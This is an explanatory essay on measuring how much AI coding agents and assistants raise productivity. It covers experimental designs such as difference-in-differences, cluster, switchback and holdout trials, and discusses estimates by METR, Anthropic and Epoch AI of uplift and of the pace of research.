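*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

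That ratio uses early 2025 as its baseline, so it includes everything else that changed at the company. For a better baseline, He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much each developer's output changed after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The main sample had 451 developers who adopted AI and 113 who, according to the tools' logs, never did. The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

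| Comparison | Output relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Main estimate, at the level of AI use in April 2026 | 1.46 |
| Average effect after adoption, adjusting for each calendar month | 1.22 |
| Average effect, using only developers who had not yet adopted as controls | 1.14 or 1.18, depending on the method |

The last two estimates aren't statistically significant at the 5% level. The main estimate of 1.46 combines a jump of about 12% at adoption with a larger gain that grew as developers used AI more. The researchers treat the larger gain as an association, because productive developers may also use AI more. They are confident that AI raised output, but not about the size of the increase.

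Interference could also bias the estimate, though the paper doesn't list it among the threats to its results. The developers in the comparison group worked at the same company, so other people's AI use could have affected them. If they spent more time reviewing colleagues' AI-written code and wrote less themselves, the baseline is too low and the estimated effect too high. If they benefited from better internal tools or automated reviews, the reverse is true. Adjusting for each calendar month also removes any benefit that AI brought to everyone at once, although that benefit is part of the full-deployment effect. The true effect of giving everyone AI could therefore lie above or below 1.46.

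Unlike the team of twenty, the company didn't leave review capacity fixed. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of people reviewing them to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. But the share of pull requests with an automated AI review also rose, from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. These changes allowed far more work through, and merged pull requests per engineer reached 2.31 times their earlier level.

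Careful human review grew much less than output. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, so commented pull requests per active developer rose by about 13% (2.09 × 21 / 39 = 1.13). The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. If the invented team counted only changes that a person had examined closely, its result would be similar to this company's.

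He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't rule out problems that take longer to appear, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

Open-source projects provide more direct evidence that one group's AI use can affect another group's output. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft-owned projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggested code as people typed. They compared projects in programming languages that Copilot officially supported with projects in other languages. Among the least active contributors, the number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 43.5%. The most experienced contributors reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits. A project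 that gave the tool only to newcomers and used its experienced developers as the baseline could have mistaken part of this drop in commits for a benefit of AI. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) also estimates that Copilot increased core developers' reviews by about 6%.

Interference can also hide a change that affects both groups. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human reviewers' comments per line fell for all types of pull request. The rate for pull requests written without AI fell close to the rate for those written with it. An analyst who compared the two only at the end would find little difference, even though both rates had fallen. The data don't show that AI caused the fall, but overloaded reviewers handling both kinds of work could produce this pattern.

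### Randomising whole teams or sites

If interference happens mostly within groups, the company can randomise the groups. This is a cluster-randomised trial, and its simplest estimator is:

uplift = average result of sites with the agent − average result of sites without it

Suppose the twenty developers form two teams of ten, each with reviewers who can handle 50 changes. The team with agents writes 100 changes and the other writes 50, but each merges 50. The estimated gain is zero, which is correct because each team works as it would if everyone had the same tools. A real trial would need many such teams.

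Randomly assigning individual Airbnb listings to higher or lower guest fees can mislead, because a guest who is put off by a higher fee may book a similar listing nearby. The treated listing loses a booking and the control listing gains one, so the difference between them is two bookings although the total hasn't changed. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) describes an Airbnb experiment that tested how much difference this makes. The researchers grouped similar listings into clusters, using data on which ones guests viewed in the same search. In a quarter of the clusters, the researchers randomly assigned individual listings to higher or lower fees. In the rest, every listing in a cluster received the same assignment.

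When listings were randomised individually, higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.207 per listing, on a scale Airbnb altered to protect its data. Holtz and colleagues estimate that interference accounted for 32.6% of this, which would leave a true reduction of about 0.14. They consider 32.6% a lower bound on the bias, because guests also choose between listings in different clusters. In a second experiment, on the prices Airbnb suggests to hosts, they estimate that interference accounted for 54% of the apparent effect, but that estimate wasn't statistically significant.

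Cluster randomisation captures interference within a site but not between sites. If offices share a login system, a script repaired at one office helps them all. Carryover, the influence of earlier conditions on later results, is mostly a problem at the start, when offices with the agent are still working through tickets from before they had it. Leaving out the first few weeks as a wash-out period reduces this bias, but it also leaves out the time and effort spent learning to use the agent.

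The main drawback of assigning the agent to whole offices is a less precise estimate. If ten offices differ from one another with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and five get the agent, the standard error of the uplift is 6 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 3.8 points. With so few offices, the 95% interval extends nearly 9 points either side of the estimate. Measuring each office before the trial and pairing similar ones can narrow the interval.

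### Switching the agent on and off

When everything is connected, the company can treat the whole desk as one unit and switch the agent on and off. Researchers in the 1930s and 1940s used this switchback design to test diets on dairy cows, and online marketplaces now use it to test prices. The company divides the trial into blocks, such as weeks, and tosses a coin for each. The estimator is:

uplift = average outcome in periods with the agent − average outcome in periods without it

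In a switchback experiment, everyone has the same treatment at any moment, so tickets handled in the same week can't create a misleading difference between groups. But effects can carry over from one week to the next. Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, give the example of a ride-hailing company comparing two ways of assigning drivers. One always sends the nearest driver, and the other, which is better, keeps drivers where they will soon be needed. Just after a switch, the nearest-driver rule starts with drivers the better rule has positioned well, while the better rule starts with badly placed drivers. The trial therefore underestimates the better rule's advantage.

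The same could happen on the service desk if backlogs last for several days. Suppose the desk would resolve 75% of tickets with the agent always on and 60% with it always off. After each switch, the resolution rate moves halfway to its new level on the first day, half of the remaining distance on the second, and so on. If the company alternates five-day weeks with and without the agent, the measured uplift is about 9 points instead of 15. Discarding the first two days after each switch raises it to about 13 but leaves only 60% of the data.

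A wash-out period can also introduce bias. If the company always discards Monday and Tuesday, it measures the agent's effect only from Wednesday to Friday, and the effect may differ on Monday if employees forget more passwords over the weekend. In Hu and Wager's solution, the analyst discards the early days of a week only if the agent's status has just changed. The coin toss leaves the status unchanged in about half the weeks, and the analyst gives the early days of those weeks roughly double weight to make up for the discarded ones.

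Hu and Wager show that in their model, the error of a standard switchback trial shrinks only with the cube root of the trial's length, so halving the error can require a trial eight times as long. With a suitable wash-out period and their correction, it requires a trial a little over four times as long.

Their result assumes that the effects of past treatment fade quickly, and the service-desk agent may violate that assumption. If it repairs the login script in its first week, the 300 monthly lockouts stop, even in later weeks when the agent is off. The comparison then leaves out the lockouts the agent prevented after that first week, and waiting a few more days doesn't help. *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) similarly warns that people's behaviour may stay changed after a treatment ends.

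To check for lasting effects, the company could use a design from *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015). It randomly divides its offices into four groups and runs the trial over two periods:

| Group | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No agent | No agent |
| 2 | Agent | Agent |
| 3 | Agent | No agent |
| 4 | No agent | Agent |

Neither group 1 nor group 3 has the agent in the second period, so any systematic difference between them is carryover. If group 3 resolves 68% of tickets and group 1 resolves 60%, the estimated carryover is 8 percentage points. The offices still need to be separate enough that one group's repairs don't affect another group.

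Testing for carryover also has limits. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (2023) describes how medical researchers used to run such a test to decide whether to use the second period's data. Critics found that the test often missed carryover, and that choosing the analysis based on its result could produce too many false positives. It is safer to choose the wash-out period in advance, based on how long backlogs are known to last.

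That paper also distinguishes two kinds of wash-out. In a passive one, nobody receives treatment for a while, which on a service desk would mean leaving tickets unanswered. In an active one, the next treatment starts immediately, but measurement waits until its effects have settled. A company will almost always need an active wash-out.

Switchbacks also provide less information than the number of tickets suggests. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) explains that their precision depends on the number of assignments. A desk that handles 10,000 tickets over 26 weekly blocks has only 26 coin tosses. Shorter blocks give more tosses, but carryover then affects a larger part of each block. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) recovers some precision by switching several units on different schedules. For the desk, the units could be several offices,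 but this works only if the offices don't interfere with one another.

Staff may also act on what they expect to happen next. If technicians know the agent will return on Monday, they could leave difficult tickets until then, which would make the week without it look worse. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes a separate test for such anticipation. Keeping the schedule secret for as long as possible would help prevent it.

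### Staggered rollouts

Companies often introduce software one site at a time, and they can randomise the order. An analyst then compares the change at sites that have received the agent with the change at sites still waiting:

uplift = (after − before at sites with the agent) − (after − before at sites still waiting)

A phased rollout allows the same kind of comparison that He and colleagues made, although their developers chose when to start. Paskov and colleagues report that one interviewee saw phased rollouts as a neglected and inexpensive opportunity, because companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once. The evidence is stronger if the order in which people get the tool depends on something unrelated to performance, such as when a server becomes available.

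A staggered rollout never takes the agent away, so carryover doesn't spoil later periods without it. But the agent's effect may grow over time, and this causes problems if the analyst uses early sites as controls for later ones. Suppose three offices resolve these percentages of tickets:

| Office | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, agent from month 2 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| B, agent from month 3 | 60 | 60 | 70 |
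| C, no agent yet | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Between months 2 and 3, office B gains 10 points after receiving the agent. Office A also gains 10 points, because its agent is still making improvements. Comparing B with A gives an uplift of zero, whereas comparing B with C gives the correct figure of 10 points.

Leaving out the first weeks after each site's start removes temporary disruption, such as training, from the estimate. It doesn't solve the problem with office A, where the effect is still growing. Using only waiting sites as controls does, but fewer of them remain as the rollout continues, so later estimates are less precise. Once every site has the agent, there are no controls left. The design captures interference within a site but not between sites. If the agent in office A repairs a system that office C also uses, C improves too, and the estimated uplift is too small.

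### A long-running group without the agent

To measure slow effects, a company can keep some randomly chosen sites without the agent for a year or more after everyone else has it. Analysts call this a long-term holdout, and the estimator is again a simple difference:

uplift at month t = average with the agent at month t − average in the holdout at month t

The holdout can reveal effects that a short switchback would miss, such as faults that appear after six months or employees who gradually stop asking colleagues for help. It also captures interference among sites with the agent, because nearly all the sites around them have it too.

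The holdout may be a poor estimate of what would happen without the agent. In the example with twenty developers, if 19 have agents, each of them merges 5.1 changes a week, while the remaining developer merges 2.6, down from 5 before the others got agents. A company that wants to use the holdout as its baseline would need to give it separate reviewers and, where possible, separate systems.

The sites in the holdout should also never have had the agent. If the company deploys it everywhere and later removes it from a few offices, those offices keep the scripts it repaired, the work it left unfinished and any habits it encouraged. A wash-out period after removal lets backlogs clear but doesn't undo the agent's permanent changes.

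Small holdouts reduce precision. With 10,000 independent tickets and success rates of 75% with the agent and 60% without it, an even split estimates the difference with a standard error of 0.9 points. If only 5% of the tickets are in the holdout, the standard error is 2.2 points. Holding out whole offices increases the standard error further, and with just one office, the analyst can't separate the agent's effect from a local event such as a manager leaving. A larger holdout would give a more precise estimate, but more of the company would go without a tool that might be useful.

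### Learning from each other's data

Even when treated and untreated people are kept apart, the comparison can be biased if the systems they use learn from the same data. Suppose half of a help desk's tickets go to a new agent and half to an old chatbot, and the company regularly retrains both on all resolved tickets. The chatbot then learns from repairs it would never have seen without the agent. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

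An invented example, based on a simplified version of their model, shows its size. Before any new training, the agent resolves 60% of tickets and the chatbot resolves 50%. Training either system on a full set of the agent's records adds 10 percentage points, and training it on a full set of the chatbot's records adds 4. Half a set adds half as much.

| Arrangement | Agent | Chatbot | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
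| Each system deployed everywhere | 70 | 54 | 16 |
| Half the tickets each, shared data | 67 | 57 | 10 |
| Half the tickets each, separate data | 65 | 52 | 13 |

With shared data, both systems gain 5 + 2 = 7 points. The agent loses some of the benefit of its own records and the chatbot gains some, so the trial understates the uplift by 6 points. Separating the data prevents this transfer but leaves each system with half as much to learn from. The agent loses more from this because its records are more useful, so the estimate is still 3 points too low.

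Randomising whole offices can give a better estimate if each system learns mostly from its own office. If only a tenth of the useful data comes from other offices, a tenth of the original bias remains, and the estimate is 15.4. The best design therefore depends on how well the company can separate its offices and on how much performance drops with less data.

Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among 1,000 items. In the worst cases, a simple experiment overestimated by nearly a factor of ten how often users accepted a system's recommendations. They also tried separating the data, separating both the data and the items on offer, and randomising clusters of users. All three designs reduced the bias on average. Clustering reduced it least in their main comparison, but it didn't add the bias that comes from having less data.

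They also found signs of the problem in a real recommendation service with millions of users. In an experiment, the service showed people in a quarter of its countries more recently published content. People in control countries with similar tastes then began to watch or read more recent content too, as would happen if the system had learned from the treated users. This correlation between countries supports that explanation but doesn't prove it.

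People can learn from shared records too. If the agent writes up its repairs in the desk's archive, technicians in the control group may start to use those write-ups. The company could give the control group a copy of the archive from before the trial and add only that group's later repairs.

### When people adapt to the agent

Employees may change how they write tickets once they learn how the agent responds. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it is meant to predict. A system that performs well on old data can perform badly after deployment because people respond to its decisions.

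Suppose the agent gives priority to tickets that contain the words "cannot work", which in the old records almost always marked an urgent problem. In a trial that covers one ticket in ten, few employees notice this. After full deployment, more employees find out and start using the phrase in tickets that aren't urgent. Of every 1,000 tickets, the agent now moves 400 to the front, but only 100 of those are urgent.

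Retraining the agent on the new tickets would make it rely less on the phrase, but employees might find another one. This cycle can continue until retraining no longer changes the agent's decisions, though the result may not be the best one available. The company would learn more from a trial that gives the agent to whole offices and lasts long enough for employees to discover what it rewards.

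## When the agent changes which tasks get done

Suppose a technician on the service desk spends an hour using the agent to build a dashboard that shows the age of every laptop in the company. Building it by hand would have taken 30 hours, but without the agent nobody would have built it, and the technician would have spent the hour on tickets. The agent therefore added the value of the dashboard minus the value of an hour's work on tickets, regardless of how long the dashboard would have taken by hand. An analyst who asks "How long would this have taken without AI?" will instead credit the agent with saving 29 hours.

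The analyst's question works well while the task mix (which tasks people choose to do and how much of each) stays the same. It becomes misleading when people take on work because the agent has made it easier.

### Three measures of uplift

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a short METR note on the economics of this problem, describe a person who divides a fixed number of hours among tasks to produce as much value as possible. AI reduces the time that some tasks take, and the person then chooses a new mix. The old tasks are those the person would do in a typical day without AI. The new tasks are those the person does once AI is available, whether or not a particular task uses it. This gives three measures:

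uplift on old tasks = Σ (t_0 × x_0) / Σ (t_1 × x_0)

uplift on new tasks = Σ (t_0 × x_1) / Σ (t_1 × x_1)

uplift in value = u(x_1) / u(x_0)

Here t_0 and t_1 are the times a task takes without and with AI, x_0 and x_1 are the amounts of that task in the old and new mixes, and u is the value of everything the person does. The sums run over all tasks.

A companion post by METR gives the example of a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request each take an hour to write. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, so daily output goes from four documents and four pull requests to four documents and eight pull requests.

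| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The uplift is 8 / 6 on the old tasks, a gain of 33%, and 12 / 8 on the new tasks, a gain of 50%. The uplift in value depends on how much the extra pull requests are worth. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, value rises from √16 = 4 to √32 = 5.66, a gain of 41%.

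The square root is only one possibility. If every pull request needed its own document, the engineer would write about 5.3 of each, and all three measures would give 33%.

### Why value lies between the other two

If the engineer chooses well, the measures always come in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The lower limit holds because the engineer could keep the old mix of tasks and do more of it. With AI, the old day's work takes 6 hours, so in an eight-hour day the engineer could do 8 / 6 = 1.33 times as much of everything. That would raise value by 33%, and an engineer who picks a different mix must be getting at least as much value from it.

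The upper limit follows from the choice the engineer made before AI. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours by hand, so the engineer could have done two-thirds of it in 8 hours. The engineer chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so those must be worth at least two-thirds as much as the new day's work. The new work is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old. Economists use the same argument to put limits on changes in the cost of living, and METR traces it to a 1924 paper by Konüs.

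Both steps assume that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. They also assume that the engineer is trying to maximise value and knows how much AI helps with each task. Of these last two assumptions, the second is weaker, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

A mistaken belief can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer wrongly thinks that AI speeds up documents and writes six documents and four pull requests. The day still takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 10 without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 25%. Value rises by only 22%, from √16 to √24. Both figures are below the 33% uplift on old tasks. METR lists other possible causes, such as people using a tool now to learn it for later, or having no strong reason to be productive.

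The gap between the limits also widens as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. In METR's second example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The uplift is 67% on old tasks, 200% on new tasks and 124% in value. An evaluator who knew only the first two figures could tell that AI had helped a lot, but not whether it had doubled the engineer's output.

Randomised trials have this problem too, because somebody has to choose the tasks. METR thinks the tasks in its own trials of developers probably lay between the old and new mixes, because the developers listed them knowing they would have AI for only some of them.

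### Cadillac tasks

The value of extra work usually falls as people do more of it. Suppose a report on recurring faults takes technicians 5 hours by hand and 1 hour with the agent, and they used to write two a month but now write ten. The agent saves 4 × 2 = 8 hours a month if we count only the original two reports, and 4 × 10 = 40 hours if we count all ten. The true gain lies between these. The eight extra reports were not worth 5 hours each, or the technicians would already have been writing them, but they are worth at least the hour that each now takes. If their value falls evenly from 5 hours to 1, they are worth 3 hours on average and take 1, a gain of 2 hours each. The total gain is 8 + 8 × 2 = 24 hours a month.

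Cunningham and Whitfill describe this as the area under a demand curve, which shows how many reports people would write depending on how long each one takes. The old-task figure leaves out the extra reports, while the new-task figure counts each of them as worth the full 5 hours.

The overstatement is worst for what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which people would never have done by hand but do in large quantities once AI makes them quick. One of the two began building personal apps with the coding agent Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. They regard the gain as modest because he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests that the apps were worth little to him compared with the time they would have taken.

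The same reasoning puts limits on the value of the laptop dashboard. The technician thought it worth an hour, and nobody had thought it worth 30. If both judgements were sound, the agent added between 0 and 29 hours. The managers could narrow that range by asking themselves the most hours they would have been willing to spend on the dashboard. If the answer is 3, the agent added 2 hours.

But work can also go undone because nobody has the skill for it or realises how much it matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody had set aside four years for the job, so Anthropic probably thought it was worth less than that, but the reduction in errors could still be worth many months of work.

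### Estimates from conversation records

Companies that run AI systems have millions of usage records, but these show only the new tasks. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, uses 100,000 conversations. For each one, Claude estimated how long a competent professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with it. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

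Tamkin and McCrory tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. The correlation between estimated and actual times, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers, who knew the projects. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The conversations had no recorded times, and Claude couldn't see work people did after closing the chat, such as correcting its answer.

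To get from a saving on single tasks to a gain for the whole economy, they used a database of occupations called O*NET, which lists the tasks in each job. METR summarises the calculation in three steps. People regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of wages. Claude makes those tasks five times as fast, which is the same as an 80% saving. The gain in productivity is then

0.11 × ln(5) ≈ 0.177

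METR gives this as roughly 17%. Spread over the ten years Tamkin and McCrory allow for adoption, it is about 1.8% a year, the figure Anthropic published. The logarithm comes from Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation. In this form, it assumes that when a task becomes 1% cheaper, people do about 1% more of it. For the fault reports, the approximation would give 2 × 5 × ln(5) ≈ 16 hours, between the 8 hours saved on old tasks and the 40 saved on new ones.

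The 11% is a share of the work people did before AI, so the result should be on the low side. But METR thinks it is probably too high, because each O*NET task is a group of many different tasks. For example, a translator might spend 2 hours a week on short messages and 8 on contracts. AI makes the messages five times as fast and doesn't help with the contracts. The same work now takes 8.4 hours, an uplift of 19%. But the recorded conversations are all about messages, so the measured saving is 80%. An analyst who applied that saving to all 10 hours would conclude that the translator had become five times as productive.

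METR disputes Anthropic's stated assumption that Claude's estimates are reliable averages across all instances of each task. Anthropic acknowledges that people probably turn to Claude for the cases where they expect it to help most. METR notes that Appel and colleagues (2026) later calculated upper and lower bounds under different assumptions about how people shift between tasks, but they still apply the same speed-up to every task within an O*NET group, so their work doesn't settle the dispute. Calculating the translator's real gain would require data that includes the contracts.

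### Transcripts of coding agents

METR (2026) applied a similar method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, collected in January 2026 from seven of its technical employees. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts of the work. METR measured the time each employee actually spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratio of estimated time to time spent ranged from about 1.5 for one employee to 13 for another.

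METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on how much more productive each person became. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, work that the person would not have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated hours. In Anthropic's internal survey, the share of such work was 27%. Suppose a week of transcripts represents 40 hours of work by hand and took 10 hours with the agent, a ratio of 4, and that 47% of those 40 hours were for work the person would not have done without AI. The ratio falls to 2.1 if that work was worth nothing, but stays at 4 if it was worth all the time it would have taken by hand.

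The measurement also has to include the rest of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours with Claude Code, working four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. The day's output would have taken 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the overall ratio is 20 / 8 = 2.5.

The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of what people estimated for the same transcripts, and were more often too high than too low. Such estimates are accurate enough to distinguish a tenfold saving from none, but not a 1.5-fold saving from a threefold one. The employee with the ratio of 13 also ran more agents at once than anyone else, averaging more than two. Running agents in parallel may have saved time, or it may have encouraged that person to start less valuable work.

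Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used three language models to estimate how long 41 core contributors' work on OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken an engineer by hand. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced work estimated at more than 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier. Nobody can work more than 24 hours in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI must have helped. But the estimates varied by model, and on the median pull request the highest was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch describes its figures as only an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

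### Eight times as much code

Counting finished code avoids the need to guess how long each task would have taken. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to work out what that figure implies about researchers' total output. His note gives his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. His simplest model is:

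output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of 8 and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^β. If researchers spent half their time coding, that factor is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

The result depends heavily on β, which Kwa set at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable. If researchers had spent only a third of their time coding, the same increase in code would give a factor of exactly 2.

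The estimated gain in total output depends much less on whether code can substitute for other research work, such as planning experiments. If it can't, researchers would use the time they save on coding for other work. They would code only 17% of the time, and AI would have to make them 23 times as fast at it for them to produce eight times as much code. If code substitutes well, they would code 83% of the time and need to be only 4.8 times as fast. Kwa estimates that total output would be 2.75 times what it is without AI in the first case and 2.91 times in the second.

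A larger difficulty is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024. AI may write more lines to do the same job. Kwa's rough figure for this comes from METR's early-2025 trial, in which ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57) on tasks where they could use AI. The trial used much older models. AI also leads people to write code that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the connections between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

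Nate Rush, a colleague who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. Putting these figures into the simplest model gives:

| Assumption | Useful code | Researcher output |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is worth the same as before | 8.0 times | 2.83 times |
| AI code is 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.09 times |
| AI code is 1.5 times as long and half is worthless | 2.7 times | 1.63 times |

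Kwa also tried a model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It gives 2.33 to 2.66 if lines of code are as useful as before, and 1.84 to 2.08 if AI code is 1.83 times as long.

He argues that longer code can't explain most of the increase. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and rose to 5.8 and 8 times in the next two quarters. To explain that rise, AI's code would have had to become much wordier in six months. His own central estimate is about 2.5. Rush agrees that a factor of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from one measure. Rush's objection is persuasive because modest changes to two uncertain assumptions move the estimate from well above 2 to well below it.

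The models also leave out any gains from using AI for work other than coding. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the first estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

### Researchers' output and the pace of research

Anthropic's statements about its overall progress seem to contradict an estimate of 2.5 or 2.8. Kwa quotes Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling caused by AI. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, again found no sustained doubling due to AI in the company's internal measures.

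Both can be true, because AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. A team that designs experiments three times as fast still has to wait for chips to run them on. Kwa uses a formula that he attributes to Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If researchers produce 2.83 times as much and computing power stays the same, research moves 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as productive. The exponents are rough guesses, and Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its own figure, so the formula shows only that the two claims are compatible.

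An estimate that holds computing power fixed isn't a forecast of the overall pace of progress, because computing power is also growing. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which under this formula speeds up research by a factor of 3^0.45 = 1.6 without any help from AI. Anthropic's test excludes that speedup because the company would have bought the chips anyway.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic put the speedup closer to a doubling. Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If "most" means more than half, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of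 about 1.45 (1 + 0.5 × 0.9) to 1.9. That would still be consistent with Anthropic's September statement, but the factor could be as high as 2.8 at the top of the confidence interval.

The baselines also differ. METR compared the pace with a year earlier, when Anthropic's staff already had coding agents, so a comparison with no AI could give a larger figure. METR also says that much of the evidence it saw could be interpreted in more than one way. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

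Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for themselves. In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of 130 research employees reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Under Greenblatt's formula, the twelvefold gain that some staff reported in October would make research almost four times as fast if every researcher had it. The measured acceleration was about half that. The difference in baselines could explain some of the gap, and tasks that are now quick but add little to the next model could explain more of it.

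### Asking people about speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking about speed and value separately. For speed, workers estimated how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times. The three questions about value, which considered what the workers, their team or their managers would find valuable, had medians between 1.4 and 2.

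The theory predicts this difference if people think of their new tasks when they answer about speed. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI helps with nothing else, the week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it, though the website may matter very little. METR had expected a larger difference than it found.

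People found the questions about value hard to answer consistently. Someone who says they would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say that they could have delivered about half of its value in one month without AI, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to these two questions. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

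The sample wasn't representative. About 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the early-2025 trial. They might also have over-corrected, or done different work.

Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. If the same people misjudge the same way each time, the trend is more reliable than any single figure. But all three estimates came from one survey, so the 2025 figure relies on memory. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who may find it easier to judge what a team's work is worth.

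### From lines of code to software people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect of AI from the first lines of code to finished software. They combined public records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which complete a task by themselves. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

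| Measure | Level after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, which are versions of the software packaged for people to use, rose by only 30%. An evaluator who counted commits would therefore report six times the gain of one who counted releases. Interactive agents alone raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

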